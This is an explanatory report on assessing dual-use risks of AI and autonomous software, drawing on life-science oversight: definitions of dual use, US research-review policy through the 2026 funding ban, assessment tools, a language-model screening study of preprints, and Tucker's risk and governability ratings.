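# Risk assessment for dual-use AI and autonomous software: what carries over from the life sciences

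## What dual use means and what a risk assessment must answer

Something is dual use if it has both a beneficial or civilian use and a harmful or military one. Nuclear technology is the usual example, since the same knowledge is used to build power stations and bombs. In 1993, the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, applied the term to the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction. People have since applied it to viruses, chemicals, encryption and, more recently, AI models and the software that steers robots and drones.

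Riebe (2023) observes in *Technology Assessment of Dual-Use ICTs* that the life sciences have discussed dual-use risks most systematically and have contributed methods for assessing and managing them. She adds that robots and software need their own treatment, building on that earlier work. An immediate difficulty is that export officials, philosophers and health bodies mean different things by "dual use".

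### Three definitions

Export law defines dual use by the distinction between civilian and military purposes. The European Union's 2021 export control regulation covers items, including software and technology, that have both, according to the official summary, EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*. A military use counts whether or not anyone considers it harmful, so the definition is broad. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2021) points out that the controls also capture many benign transfers, such as the software in self-driving cars. The definition is also too narrow in one respect, because it excludes a program that helps criminals but has no military use.

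In *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, the philosopher John Forge (2009) sought a definition that regulators could act on. Almost anything could have some bad use, so a category based on possible misuse alone would be too large to control. Forge therefore ties the label to what actual people are able and willing to do. He defines an item as dual use if there is a high enough risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that someone will use it in an improvised weapon. In both cases, weapons must not be the item's primary purpose. An item can be knowledge, technology or an artefact, meaning a physical product. The technique for spraying bacteria on gypsy moths is dual-use technology because it would also spray anthrax. Ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that bomb-makers use, is a dual-use artefact in places where bomb-makers are present.

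An item can therefore become dual use and later stop being so. Forge's example is a pair of scissors, which he counts as dual use from the airport security screen until the passenger leaves baggage claim. He gives no figure for "high enough" or "great enough". He also assumes that all weapons innovation is bad, even when a friendly state does it in self-defence, and leaves the argument for this to his other writings. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter object in *Creative Uses of IT* that Forge's definition leaves out every technology that can do harm without being part of a weapon.

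The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, defines dual-use research of concern (DURC) without mentioning weapons. Its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) describes DURC as research done for peaceful and beneficial purposes that "could easily be misapplied to do harm with no, or only minor, modification". WHO's wider term, dual-use research, covers work whose results somebody could intentionally misuse, whether or not misuse would be easy. The harms WHO considers are to the health of people, animals, plants and agriculture, and to the environment. An earlier WHO wording from 2020, which Riebe and colleagues reprint, included "easily" but not the clause about modification. That clause is hard to apply to software, because a modification could count as minor if it changes only ten lines of code, if it takes only an afternoon,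 or if a beginner could make it.

WHO wrote this for biologists but says the principles apply to other sciences. Its *Ensuring responsible use of life sciences research* names engineering and information technology as fields where the same concern can arise.

### A navigation program under each definition

Suppose a university laboratory writes a program that lets a drone navigate by camera images, without a satellite signal, and intends it for surveying crops. Righetti, a roboticist, and Boulanin, an arms control researcher, give this type of program as an example in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026). They think its use in drone surveillance and drone strikes is easy to foresee.

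Under the civil-military definition, the program is dual use as soon as it works, whatever the laboratory intends, because a farmer's drone and an army's scout drone both have to know where they are. That alone does not mean anyone needs a licence. Riebe and colleagues explain that the EU exempts software in the public domain from its control list. But according to the regulation's preamble on EUR-Lex, sending dual-use software abroad electronically should also be controlled. If programs of this type were on the list, the laboratory might therefore need permission to send its program to one foreign customer but not to put it on the internet for everybody.

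Under Forge's definition, the assessor has to look for a person or group that poses a threat. A drone that carries explosives to a target is a weapon, and Righetti and Boulanin recount that armed groups such as the Islamic State have used commercial drones and open-source software in attacks for almost a decade. That seems to be a sufficient threat. A drone used only for surveillance is not a weapon, so the definition does not cover it unless the drone finds targets for a weapon.

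Under WHO's definition, whether the work qualifies depends on the form in which the laboratory publishes it. Equations in a paper take months of engineering to turn into software that can fly a drone. A tested, documented package that runs on a shop-bought drone may need only a new destination, which comes close to "no, or only minor, modification". Strikes injure people, so they fall within WHO's list of harms. Spying on dissidents does not obviously damage anyone's health, so on a literal reading this definition also excludes it.

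The same program is therefore dual use without qualification for an export official, dual use for Forge because some people would misuse it, and of concern to WHO only once it is easy enough to run. Righetti and Boulanin choose a broader definition than any of these, under which a technology is dual use if its developers intend a use that is good, or at least not bad, and an unintended use is potentially harmful. This definition covers both strikes and spying, but Forge's complaint applies to it because it excludes very little. Riebe and colleagues report a 2016 argument by Lin that information technology should not be called dual use at all, because it is general-purpose and not harmful in itself. That argument has some force against calling software in general dual use, but much less against applying the term to a particular program whose functions can be listed. Since the broad definition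 includes almost everything, a risk assessment has to separate the serious cases from the trivial ones.

### From hazard to risk

WHO's glossary defines a hazard as an object, situation or piece of information with the potential to cause harm. Risk also takes into account how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The navigation program on a public server is a hazard. Assessing its risk requires estimating how likely someone is to fly an armed drone with it, how many people that would hurt, and how often. Likelihood can be high while severity is low, or the reverse. Righetti and Boulanin compare an open-source surgical robot, which someone could certainly misuse to injure a patient, with drone flight software, which is more open to direct misuse and can do damage over a much larger area.

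They divide risk assessment into steps, starting with identification and analysis, where the assessor asks what could go wrong, how likely that is and what would follow. Likelihood depends partly on how mature the work is and partly on whether it reaches people through a public code repository, a compiled library with few controls, or an article behind a paywall. Even an expert may be unable to use code without documentation. To judge severity, the assessor considers who or what would be harmed, whether the event would happen once in one place or repeatedly in many, and whether the misuse would do the harm directly or set off something else that does.

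The next step is evaluation, in which the assessor judges whether the risk is tolerable, often with a risk matrix. In the example Righetti and Boulanin give, the assessor scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two scores. If misuse of the navigation program is likely (3) and the harm from each misuse is moderate (2), the product is 6, which the matrix marks as high. A high risk should be drastically reduced or avoided altogether.

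Multiplying ranks as if they were quantities is a rough method. An unlikely but terrible event scores 3, and so does a frequent but slight one. A score of 3 is medium in the grid but low in the key underneath, so an assessor who found a small chance of catastrophe could read off either "introduce measures to reduce the risk" or "perhaps do nothing". A score of 6 also falls in two bands of the key. These are probably slips in an illustration, but they occur where the choice of label matters most.

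Evaluation also means weighing the risks against the benefits, such as faster research and gains in health or safety. People will disagree in ways a risk matrix can't resolve, because a company, a farmer and someone living under the drones have different things to lose. Righetti and Boulanin accept that part of the judgement is subjective and recommend that people with different views make it together and publish their reasons. The life sciences also still lack an international standard for weighing the risks and benefits of dual-use research, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026).

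The last step is treatment. The laboratory can accept the risk and publish, or avoid it by pausing the project or keeping the program to itself. It can mitigate the risk, for instance by releasing the program in stages and watching for misuse in between, giving access only to vetted researchers, or leaving out some functions. Or it can transfer the risk, which for Righetti and Boulanin means alerting colleagues or a government who may be better placed to deal with it. Choosing a treatment is usually called risk management, as distinct from the assessment that precedes it, although WHO counts the assessment as part of risk management.

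### Accident and misuse

Autonomous software can cause harm by accident or through deliberate misuse. A drone's navigation program might mistake a shadow for a landmark and fly the drone into a crowd, or a person might aim the drone at the crowd. Biologists have separate words for protection against each. Biosafety, in WHO's usage, means the containment measures and practices that prevent unintentional exposure to a biological agent, such as through a torn glove, or its inadvertent release. Biosecurity is the protection and control of agents, equipment, data and skills so that nobody steals, diverts or misuses them. A missing vial, for example, may be a biosecurity problem.

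The distinction affects how to estimate likelihood. An engineer can estimate how often a system fails by running it many times and counting the failures. This method doesn't work for thefts or attacks, because an attacker picks the weakest point, studies the precautions and may wait until they lapse. A record without incidents is therefore decent evidence that a machine is reliable, but rather poor evidence that no one is planning to misuse it.

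WHO treats oversight of dual-use research as a separate pillar alongside biosafety and laboratory biosecurity. This makes sense because containment and locks are of little help when the danger is a result that researchers intend to publish. Riebe and colleagues trace WHO's definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC) partly to worries about accidents, but the 2022 glossary gives accidents their own entry and defines dual-use research in terms of intentional misuse.

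Some software incidents fall between deliberate misuse and accident. Among the security risks of open robotics, Righetti and Boulanin mention an attempt by unknown people to plant a backdoor in XZ Utils, a package that comes with the Linux operating system. If such an attempt had succeeded against a robot's software, the resulting harm would not have been an accident, even though neither the robot's owner nor the software's developers intended it.

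### Weights, agents and copies

Software is open-source if anyone may read, use and change its source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers write. An AI model is also a program, but its behaviour depends less on rules that a programmer wrote than on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that a training process has adjusted to fit a large amount of data. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file, the code to run it and a large enough computer can use the model.

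A developer can keep a model's weights on its own machines and let customers send in requests, which allows it to refuse some requests and close some accounts. It can also publish the weights, making the model "open-weight", so that anyone may download, run and alter it. Meta's Llama models are open-weight, and Righetti and Boulanin cite reports that both the American and the Chinese military use them.

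A derivative version is a copy that someone has altered or combined with other software. Altering an ordinary program means editing its code, while altering a model usually means training it further on new examples. This training changes the weights and may weaken the model's safeguards, which are the measures in or around it meant to prevent harmful use. WHO's phrase about minor modification is awkward to apply to models, because a change that takes little effort can have a large effect.

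An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person directing each one. The crop-survey drone is autonomous in flight because its program chooses the turns once the farmer has picked the field. A software agent is an autonomous system without a body, now usually a language model with access to tools such as a web browser or a command line. Ordinary code passes the model a goal, and the model produces text that names a tool and an instruction for it. The code carries out the instruction and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. Agents make accidents and misuse even harder to tell apart. A user can direct an agent to do damage, but the agent may also take a harmful step that neither the user nor the developer wanted. Under WHO's definition, that is an accident because the harm was unintended, even if the sequence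 of steps looks purposeful.

Methods developed for laboratories are hard to apply to all of this because programs are easier to copy and harder to withdraw than pathogens. Someone who wants to misuse a pathogen has to obtain, grow, store and move it, and each stage takes equipment and skill and carries some risk of discovery. Anyone who has a copy of a program can duplicate it, alter it and keep it indefinitely, even if the developer deletes the original. Forge noted that a failure to control the supply of an artefact on one occasion need not be permanent, whereas knowledge of how to make a weapon cannot be withdrawn once it is released. A program is an artefact, but it resembles knowledge in this respect, and it also performs the task instead of merely describing it. The contrast with biology is one of degree. Nobody can recall a published method for altering a virus either, though its reader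 still needs a laboratory, and a navigation program still needs a drone. But drones are sold in shops, and Righetti and Boulanin judge that any motivated person or group could build a mobile weapon from open designs and off-the-shelf parts, while only a few well-resourced actors could obtain biological weapons.

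## How the life sciences review dual-use research

Biologists who review dual-use research mostly compare a proposed experiment with a list of results that would be dangerous if misused. *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), by a committee of the US National Research Council, contains the list that later ones build on. Most people call it the Fink report, after the committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink.

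### From seven experiments to a funding ban

The Fink report names seven "experiments of concern". They are experiments that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species a pathogen infects
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
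- make a biological agent or toxin usable as a weapon.

The committee wanted the biosafety committees that already checked genetic engineering at universities to review this work before it started. It did not want to forbid the work.

Seven broad effects cover a lot of ordinary medicine, because doctors also need to know how bacteria become resistant to drugs. In 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, proposed a narrower criterion. Research is of concern if people can reasonably anticipate, on current understanding, that it will yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, animals, plants, the environment or materiel. Almost any finding in microbiology could help an attacker after enough further work, and the word "directly" excludes findings that need such work.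 The criterion doesn't specify how much further work is enough to exclude a finding, so reviewers have the same difficulty with "directly" as with "easily" in WHO's definition.

The criterion became federal policy in March 2012, during an argument over two laboratories that had made bird flu transmissible between ferrets. Under the policy, federal agencies checked the research they funded against 15 agents and toxins, among them Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, and against seven effects. The effects largely matched Fink's, but the government dropped weaponisation and added two others, making a host population more susceptible and reconstituting an extinct agent. A project counted as dual-use research of concern (DURC) only if it involved a listed agent, could be expected to produce a listed effect and also met the criterion. In 2014 a second policy made universities and other research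 institutions responsible for finding such projects and required each to set up a review body. Guidance from 2017 added a separate review by the funding department for work likely to produce a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen.

The short list of agents made screening quick, because a researcher whose microbe was not on it could stop there. But it also meant that nobody had to review a worrying experiment on an unlisted microbe. The 2024 policy lengthened the list, raised the number of effects to nine and brought pandemic pathogens under the same rules. It was due to come into force on 6 May 2025.

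On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function research gives a microbe a new or stronger property. Under the order, federal funders had to suspend the dangerous kind, and the White House science office had 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. Two days later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, announced in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that it would accept no new applications for such work. In June it turned to projects already under way, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). A Chinese news feature, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that 40 projects were suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis.

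The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014 and 2024 and the 2017 guidance. It describes itself as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach and has no list of agents, but it does list seven outcomes, nearly the same as those in the 2012 policy. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against risky experiments, writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that most of these outcomes were already in the Fink report. A direct comparison shows that five of the seven were. The larger change is in what happens when research matches an outcome on the list. The Fink committee and the earlier DURC policies called for reviewers to manage such research, whereas the new policy bars federal funding for it.

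### One project, step by step

Suppose a university microbiologist wants NIH money to study how the tuberculosis bacterium becomes resistant to a new antibiotic, so that doctors can keep the drug working longer. The 2014 policy would not have applied, because the bacterium was not among its 15 agents. Under the 2026 policy, the microbiologist has to complete a three-part screening of the project before applying.

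One question is whether the project uses a biological agent. The policy defines this as any microorganism, infectious material or biologically derived toxin that can harm a living thing, damage food, water or equipment, or spoil natural resources, which includes the bacterium that causes tuberculosis.

The microbiologist then compares the project with the seven outcomes, which are:

- making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from molecules of the opposite handedness to those in nature
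- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- giving the agent resistance to useful treatments, or helping it evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
- changing the species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent.

The tuberculosis project plainly touches on resistance.

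The remaining question is whether the research could have "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples are a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses for an important farm product. Competent people could disagree about whether a project meets this criterion. An escaped strain of resistant tuberculosis would be serious for anyone who caught it, but tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, which is why critics of the 2025 suspensions thought it an odd target.

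The microbiologist must put the answer in writing. If the project might qualify, the microbiologist and the university's review body write a first analysis of its risks and benefits. The review body has at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest, and the government encourages universities to include people from the local community. A designated university official certifies the application, and NIH staff check it for anything the university missed.

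If NIH is considering funding the project, the microbiologist and the review body write a full risk-benefit assessment and a mitigation plan. NIH passes both to a single government-wide board, whose members are officials and experts in fields from microbiology and clinical medicine to ethics and law enforcement. The board should answer within 90 days, or within 30 if the work is urgent for public health or national security. The board makes a recommendation, and NIH decides. The policy calls the board an independent third party, although the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it.

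The board's task is to make sure that the project stays outside the banned category, not to decide whether the risk is worth taking. Research with a "substantial risk" of one of the seven outcomes is banned if the consequences could be serious. Research that merely could produce one is "potential" gain-of-function research and may go ahead after review. The policy defines "potential" as a likelihood that experts would consider non-trivial, but it does not define "substantial", so it does not specify how likely an outcome must be for a project to be banned. According to a footnote, reviewers should also weigh the benefit of research towards medical countermeasures against the possible harm. It is unclear whether a large benefit could allow a project with a substantial risk to go ahead.

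Supporters and critics of the policy view its vagueness differently. Wain-Hobson welcomes case-by-case oversight of the grey areas because no list can anticipate everything that biologists will try. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the US health department's preparedness office, describes the policy as replacing several complex and subjective standards with a single clear one. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, says in the feature on 虎嗅网 that the policy could prove either too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins, expects it to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

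A mitigation plan begins with changes to the experiment that prevent the banned outcome. For instance, the microbiologist might use a weakened strain that cannot cause disease. The plan then sets out safeguards, such as cybersecurity, limits on who may enter the laboratory or handle the materials, controls on passing technology to others, and notice to a journal before submission. Under the 2014 policy, a plan could allow DURC to proceed with precautions, but the U.S. Government now states that plans may not be used for this.

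After funding begins, the university's review body checks at least once a year that the microbiologist is following the plan. If the work unexpectedly looks like banned research, the microbiologist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If a researcher fails to recognise and report such a change, both the researcher and the university can lose current federal funding and up to five years of future life-science funding. The board may also audit up to 25 per cent of the statements in which researchers declared that their projects raised no concern. These audits are sensible because researchers screen their own projects first, and reviewers would otherwise never learn what they overlooked.

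### At publication

Reviewers have much less control over publication. If a journal asks, the authors must describe their precautions and the outcome of the review in a cover letter. The policy suggests, but does not require, that journals consider a stricter review for such manuscripts. Universities are to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, although by then the researchers may have presented the results at several conferences.

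The ferret studies are an example of review at the publication stage. Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted their papers in 2011. The Science Advisory Board recommended that the journals print the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. In March 2012 it examined revised manuscripts and changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full that year. When the board first met about them, the experiments were over and the manuscripts had reached editors and referees, so the only choice left was how much to print. The main argument for screening proposals is that a reviewer can still ask for a different experiment at that stage.

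Preprint servers, where researchers post papers before any journal has accepted them, weaken publication review further. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* that authors can avoid a strict journal by posting on a server with looser checks or none. Between 2017 and 2019, journals tried a reporting form on which authors disclosed any dual-use oversight, but it had a free-text box for this and no structure for explaining how anyone had assessed the risk.

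### The rules in December 2026

The ban on federal funding is in force, but the procedure for borderline projects may not yet be running. The July policy gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October, to create the board and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance, though an earlier passage allows 180 days for the guidance. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review bodies.

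NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, said that projects the agency had already flagged would stay paused until it set its own requirements. The general suspension ends only when both the guidance and the board exist. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, still listed the NIH guidance as awaited as of its newest entry, on 16 November, one day before the deadline. Unless NIH has published the guidance since, the tuberculosis project in the example would have to wait, whatever its merits.

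The policy does not change other rules. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins must still comply with the Federal Select Agent Program, and export controls still apply. NIH's older guidelines on genetic engineering also remain in force, but its *Request for Comment* (2026) includes a draft replacement that would cover all biohazards and strengthen the role of university biosafety committees. The comment period closed in October.

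All of this is American. According to Sharma and colleagues, fewer than 25 countries have a formal framework for overseeing DURC.

### What the assessment tools ask

A policy determines who has to assess a project, but the assessors also need a method. Four well-known tools differ mainly in what they assess: a technology, a whole system of oversight, a single project or a particular misuse.

The US National Academies published a framework for synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological parts and organisms, in *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018). It is for comparing capabilities, such as the ability to rebuild a known virus, and not for approving individual experiments. Assessors consider four factors:

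- **Usability of the technology:** how easy and expensive it is to use, and how fast it is improving.
- **Usability as a weapon:** whether someone could produce and deliver the result, how many people it would harm and how predictable it would be.
- **Requirements of actors:** what expertise, resources and size of organisation an attacker would need.
- **Potential for mitigation:** how well society could prevent an attack, recognise it, trace it and deal with the consequences.

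The last factor has no counterpart among the Fink report's seven experiments. If two capabilities are equally easy to misuse, the one that an existing vaccine protects against is less worrying. The experts who apply the framework rank capabilities rather than estimate the chance of an attack, which is wise because there have been almost no attacks on which to base an estimate.

WHO's 2022 framework is the broadest of the four. It sets out values and principles, and what governments, research institutions, funders, publishers and scientists can each do to put them into practice. A health ministry that has no rules on dual-use research could use it to decide which bodies to create. It would be less useful to the tuberculosis researcher, who needs an answer about one project, because it provides no score or threshold.

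The Dual-Use Quickscan, a web form from the Biosecurity Office in the Netherlands, helps researchers check their own work for dual-use concerns. Its 15 questions cover the agent, the knowledge and technology that the research would produce, and the consequences of misuse. If an answer suggests a concern, the researcher should talk to a biosecurity specialist. A false alarm leads only to a conversation, but a careless "no" means that a real concern goes no further. The form therefore depends on how well its user understands misuse, and Himmel (2023) observes in *Biosecurity Risk Assessment in the Life Sciences* that life scientists learn biosafety as part of their training but are often unfamiliar with biosecurity.

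In a paper for SIPRI, Himmel proposes a toolkit that individual practitioners could use. The scientist first analyses what in the project could do harm, then estimates the risk of misuse, and then looks for ways to reduce it. For Himmel, the potential for misuse depends on how accessible the item is, how easy it is to misuse and how much harm would result. The scientist gives this potential a number and plots the risk on a grid of probability against impact.

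He tries out the grid on tiny particles that carry drugs through the body, assuming that a hostile state wants to load them with a toxin. Naming the attacker makes the probability easier to think about, since a state has laboratories and money that a lone criminal lacks. The same particles could get a different rating for a different attacker, so assessors should state which attacker they assumed. Under the American policy, a reviewer has to judge how likely the experiment is to produce a dangerous result, but doesn't have to say who would misuse it.

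### How well review works

In the ferret vote, eighteen experts read the same manuscript after months of debate and split two to one. This was one of the hardest cases in the field's history, so it can't be used to estimate how often reviewers disagree in general, but it does show that expertise and good information are not always enough for a consensus.

If about half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, the broad definition caught a great deal of research on an existing, treatable disease. Critics also complained that officials had stopped antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen. An error rate cannot be calculated from these suspensions, though, because nobody has compared the 40 projects with an agreed set of dangerous ones.

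Sharma and colleagues measured how much published biology resembles DURC. They collected only the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology. A keyword search for agents, techniques and policy terms narrowed these to 2,361, or 4.5 per cent. The researchers then had a language model, GPT-4.1, score the 1,000 most recent from 0 to 5 on each of 17 criteria. Nine criteria covered DURC and three covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The researchers devised the other five, which they called governance criteria, to cover practical detail such as production methods. The model scored every abstract three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the researchers flagged a preprint if its average score on any criterion reached 3.

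They flagged 232 of the 1,000. Of these, 114 reached the threshold on a DURC criterion, 142 on a pandemic criterion and 53 on a governance criterion, with some overlap. The flagged share of 23 per cent applies only to preprints that passed the keyword search, which had already discarded more than 95 per cent. If the 1,000 are typical of the 2,361, the flagged share of all the preprints is about 1 per cent, and about half that for the DURC criteria alone.

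Consistency between the three runs was moderate. The researchers measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, 0.80 is good enough for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. GPT-4.1's values ran from 0.33 to just under 0.80. Eight of the 17 criteria reached 0.67, one of them only after rounding, and the criteria on practical detail had the lowest values.

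Even a perfect alpha would show only that the model's scores are consistent, not that they are right. The team also scored the keyword-selected preprints with an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. On a scale of 0 to 5, its average score was 0.19, against 1.16 for GPT-4.1, so a fixed threshold of 3 would probably flag far fewer papers with gpt-oss-120b. The researchers take the gap as part of the evidence that their method separates relevant papers from irrelevant ones, but it seems to be at least as much evidence that the number of flags depends on the choice of model.

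They also ran two checks on papers that should score low. The average score was 0.020 for 500 random preprints that the keyword search had rejected, and 0.001 for 500 from a server mostly for physics, mathematics and computer science. These results show that the model can identify irrelevant material, but they are weaker evidence that the keyword search missed nothing. An average of 0.020 over 17 criteria and 500 papers adds up to 170 points, so as many as 56 of the rejected papers could have reached the threshold on one criterion, or none could have.

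There are also slips in the reporting. One table lists the open-weight model as having ten criteria at or above 0.67, but only five of the values shown are that high. Two criteria have inconsistent names, so it is unclear whether the most frequent DURC flag, applied to 3.5 per cent of papers, means a changed host range or greater transmissibility.

The largest limitation is that no sizeable group of human experts checked the flags. One flagged abstract came from a study of how bat coronaviruses might spread to other species, the kind of work health agencies need. Sharma and colleagues state that a flag marks information resembling DURC and does not measure anyone's ability to use it. Abstracts also leave out the methods, where most of the usable detail would be. Sharma and colleagues suggest that biosafety committees use the scores to decide which submissions experts should read first. That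 seems reasonable as long as a low score does not exempt a paper from review, since nobody has measured how many dangerous papers score low.

### What the reviews depend on

These reviews work, to the extent that they do, because dangerous biology needs things that a government or a university can count, lock up or refuse to fund. Without those controls, the reviews would achieve little.

A list of agents gives reviewers a place to start, because "Does this project use Ebola virus?" has a definite answer, unlike "Could this project do serious harm?" Under the 2026 policy, grant decisions no longer use a list, which has led to the uncertainty over tuberculosis. The Select Agent Program still has one, and a laboratory must register before it may possess a listed agent, so inspectors know which laboratories to visit.

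Most of the pressure to comply comes from funders. A biologist who depends on federal grants has a strong reason not to risk losing them for five years, and so does the biologist's university. This pressure doesn't apply to research done without public money. The U.S. Government concedes that it needs new legislation to end dangerous, privately funded gain-of-function research, and it only strongly encourages institutions that take no federal money to follow similar procedures. Himmel finds the same gap internationally, with academic and public research reasonably well covered and private companies less so.

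Materials are another point of control. Many experiments need synthetic DNA, which most laboratories order from a supplier, and the supplier can check both the sequence and the customer. According to the list kept by Harvard Medical School, researchers with NIH funding must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow the new national screening policy by 13 July 2027. A similar rule for benchtop machines that make DNA follows in October 2027. It is needed because a laboratory that owns such a machine can make DNA without placing an order that a supplier could refuse.

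Finally, written instructions are rarely enough. Biologists rely on tacit skill, practical know-how that people learn by doing the work and find hard to write down. Lacking this skill slows an attacker who has only read the paper, though how much is uncertain. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND studied transcripts from a 2025 trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with help from language models. According to a summary of the analysis in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, the models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit skill was probably not the only thing holding the novices back.

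The 2026 policy's reliance on the laboratory is clearest in its treatment of computer work. The ban does not cover building models and software, or even using them to design new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern is involved. The review begins when somebody proposes to make the agent. For a pathogen, that still leaves time to intervene between the design and the harm.

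## Rating a technology's risk when it can be copied and modified

Reviewers can ask a laboratory to make an experiment safer, but governments also have to decide which technologies need rules and what kinds of rules could work. Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist in chemical and biological weapons, developed a method for this with a group of authors who studied 14 technologies, from gene therapy to the synthesis of viruses. *Double-Edged Innovations* (Tucker, 2010), written for an agency of the US Defense Department, sets out an early version, and *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012), a book Tucker edited, contains the finished one. The method suits software better than most biosecurity tools do because it rates how controllable a technology is separately from how dangerous it is.

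### Nine factors

Four factors make up the risk of misuse:

- accessibility: whether anyone can buy the technology, and whether the cost is within the means of an individual, a group or only a state
- ease of misuse: how much expertise and tacit skill a person needs, and whether less expert people are becoming able to use it
- magnitude of harm: deaths, injuries, economic costs, fear and disruption, and damage to the treaties against such weapons
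- imminence: how soon a malicious person could exploit the technology in its present state.

Five more make up governability, which is how far anyone can control the technology's spread and use:

- embodiment: hardware is easier to control than information, which people can pass on undetected
- maturity: control is easiest between advanced development and early sales, when the risk is already visible but there are still few makers and buyers
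- convergence: a technology that draws on many disciplines is harder to control, because each has its own practitioners and habits
- rate of advance: the faster a technology improves, the harder it is for rules to keep pace
- international diffusion: the fewer countries have the technology, the less they need to coordinate.

Michael Moodie, a former US arms control official, lists the same nine in the Arms Control Association's *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, a review of the finished book.

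The assessor scores each factor high, medium or low and averages the scores. Tucker's examples include the chemical microreactor, a miniature device for making chemicals under precise control. It scores medium for ease of misuse, because adapting it to make chemical weapons takes considerable skill. It scores high on the other three factors, because firms already sell it and a small, hidden plant could produce large quantities of poison. Its overall risk is high. Gene therapy scores medium for accessibility and low on the other three factors, so its overall risk is low.

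To rate medium or high, a technology must also have the potential to do more harm through misuse than existing technologies allow. Magnetic stimulation of the brain doesn't meet this requirement because someone misusing it could harm only one person at a time.

Tucker also defines the overall risk levels in words. Risk is high if misuse is imminent and could cause large-scale harm, medium if only one of these is true, and low if neither is. These definitions leave out accessibility and ease of misuse, so they can lead to a different rating from the average.

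### From ratings to rules

If the risk is low, policymakers put the technology on a watch list and look at it again later. If the risk is medium or high, the governability rating determines which measures are realistic:

- high governability: hard law, meaning binding rules such as statutes, licences and export controls, along with anything weaker
- medium governability: soft law, such as voluntary guidelines and industry self-regulation, along with informal norms
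- low governability: informal norms only, such as codes of conduct, training, and safe channels for whistle-blowers.

Policymakers then compare the costs and benefits of particular measures. For DNA synthesis, a government could register the machines, license the companies that use them, or have those companies screen orders for dangerous sequences.

In his Arms Control Association review, Moodie praises the method's discipline but finds almost no guidance on how to combine measures once a technology has been rated. He also doubts that another group of equally good experts would reach the same ratings. The differences in ratings between the two versions support that doubt. In 2010, Tucker's team rated the synthesis of viral genomes high on both risk and governability. By Moodie's account of the book, only microreactors still had that double rating two years later, while viral synthesis had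 one high and one medium. Psychoactive drugs went the other way, from low governability to a combination of high and medium. The technologies can't have changed much in two years, so the experts had probably changed their minds.

Moodie's other objection is that Tucker presumes some people will want to do harm. Tucker did this because assessors would otherwise have to guess at motives without evidence. But a case study in the same project shows that motives matter, because a toxic pesticide became a weapon when officials went looking for one. In the early 1950s, officials at Porton Down, Britain's chemical weapons laboratory, asked chemical firms to tell them about compounds too poisonous to sell. A failed pesticide called Amiton reached them from the chemical industry and became the first of the V-series nerve agents.

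### Viral genomes and an open-weight model

*Synthetic biology, security and governance* (Lentzos 2012) gives a version of the book's chapter on viral genomes. It describes what a misuser would need but doesn't score each factor, so the scores below, including those for the language model, are this report's own. A general-purpose model's risk differs for each misuse, so the table covers only one, the mass production of fraudulent messages. In the last five rows, "high" means easy to govern.

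| Factor | Synthesis of viral genomes, 2012 | Open-weight language model, used for fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Medium: about 50 companies can make gene-length DNA | High: anyone may download the weights |
| Ease of misuse | Low: a misuser needs long laboratory training and must still grow and spread the virus | High: the user gives instructions in ordinary language |
| Magnitude | High: an epidemic, in the worst case | Medium: many victims, who mostly lose money |
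| Imminence | High: laboratories have already rebuilt viruses | High: current models can write the messages |
| Embodiment | Medium: machines and chemicals as well as data | Low: a file |
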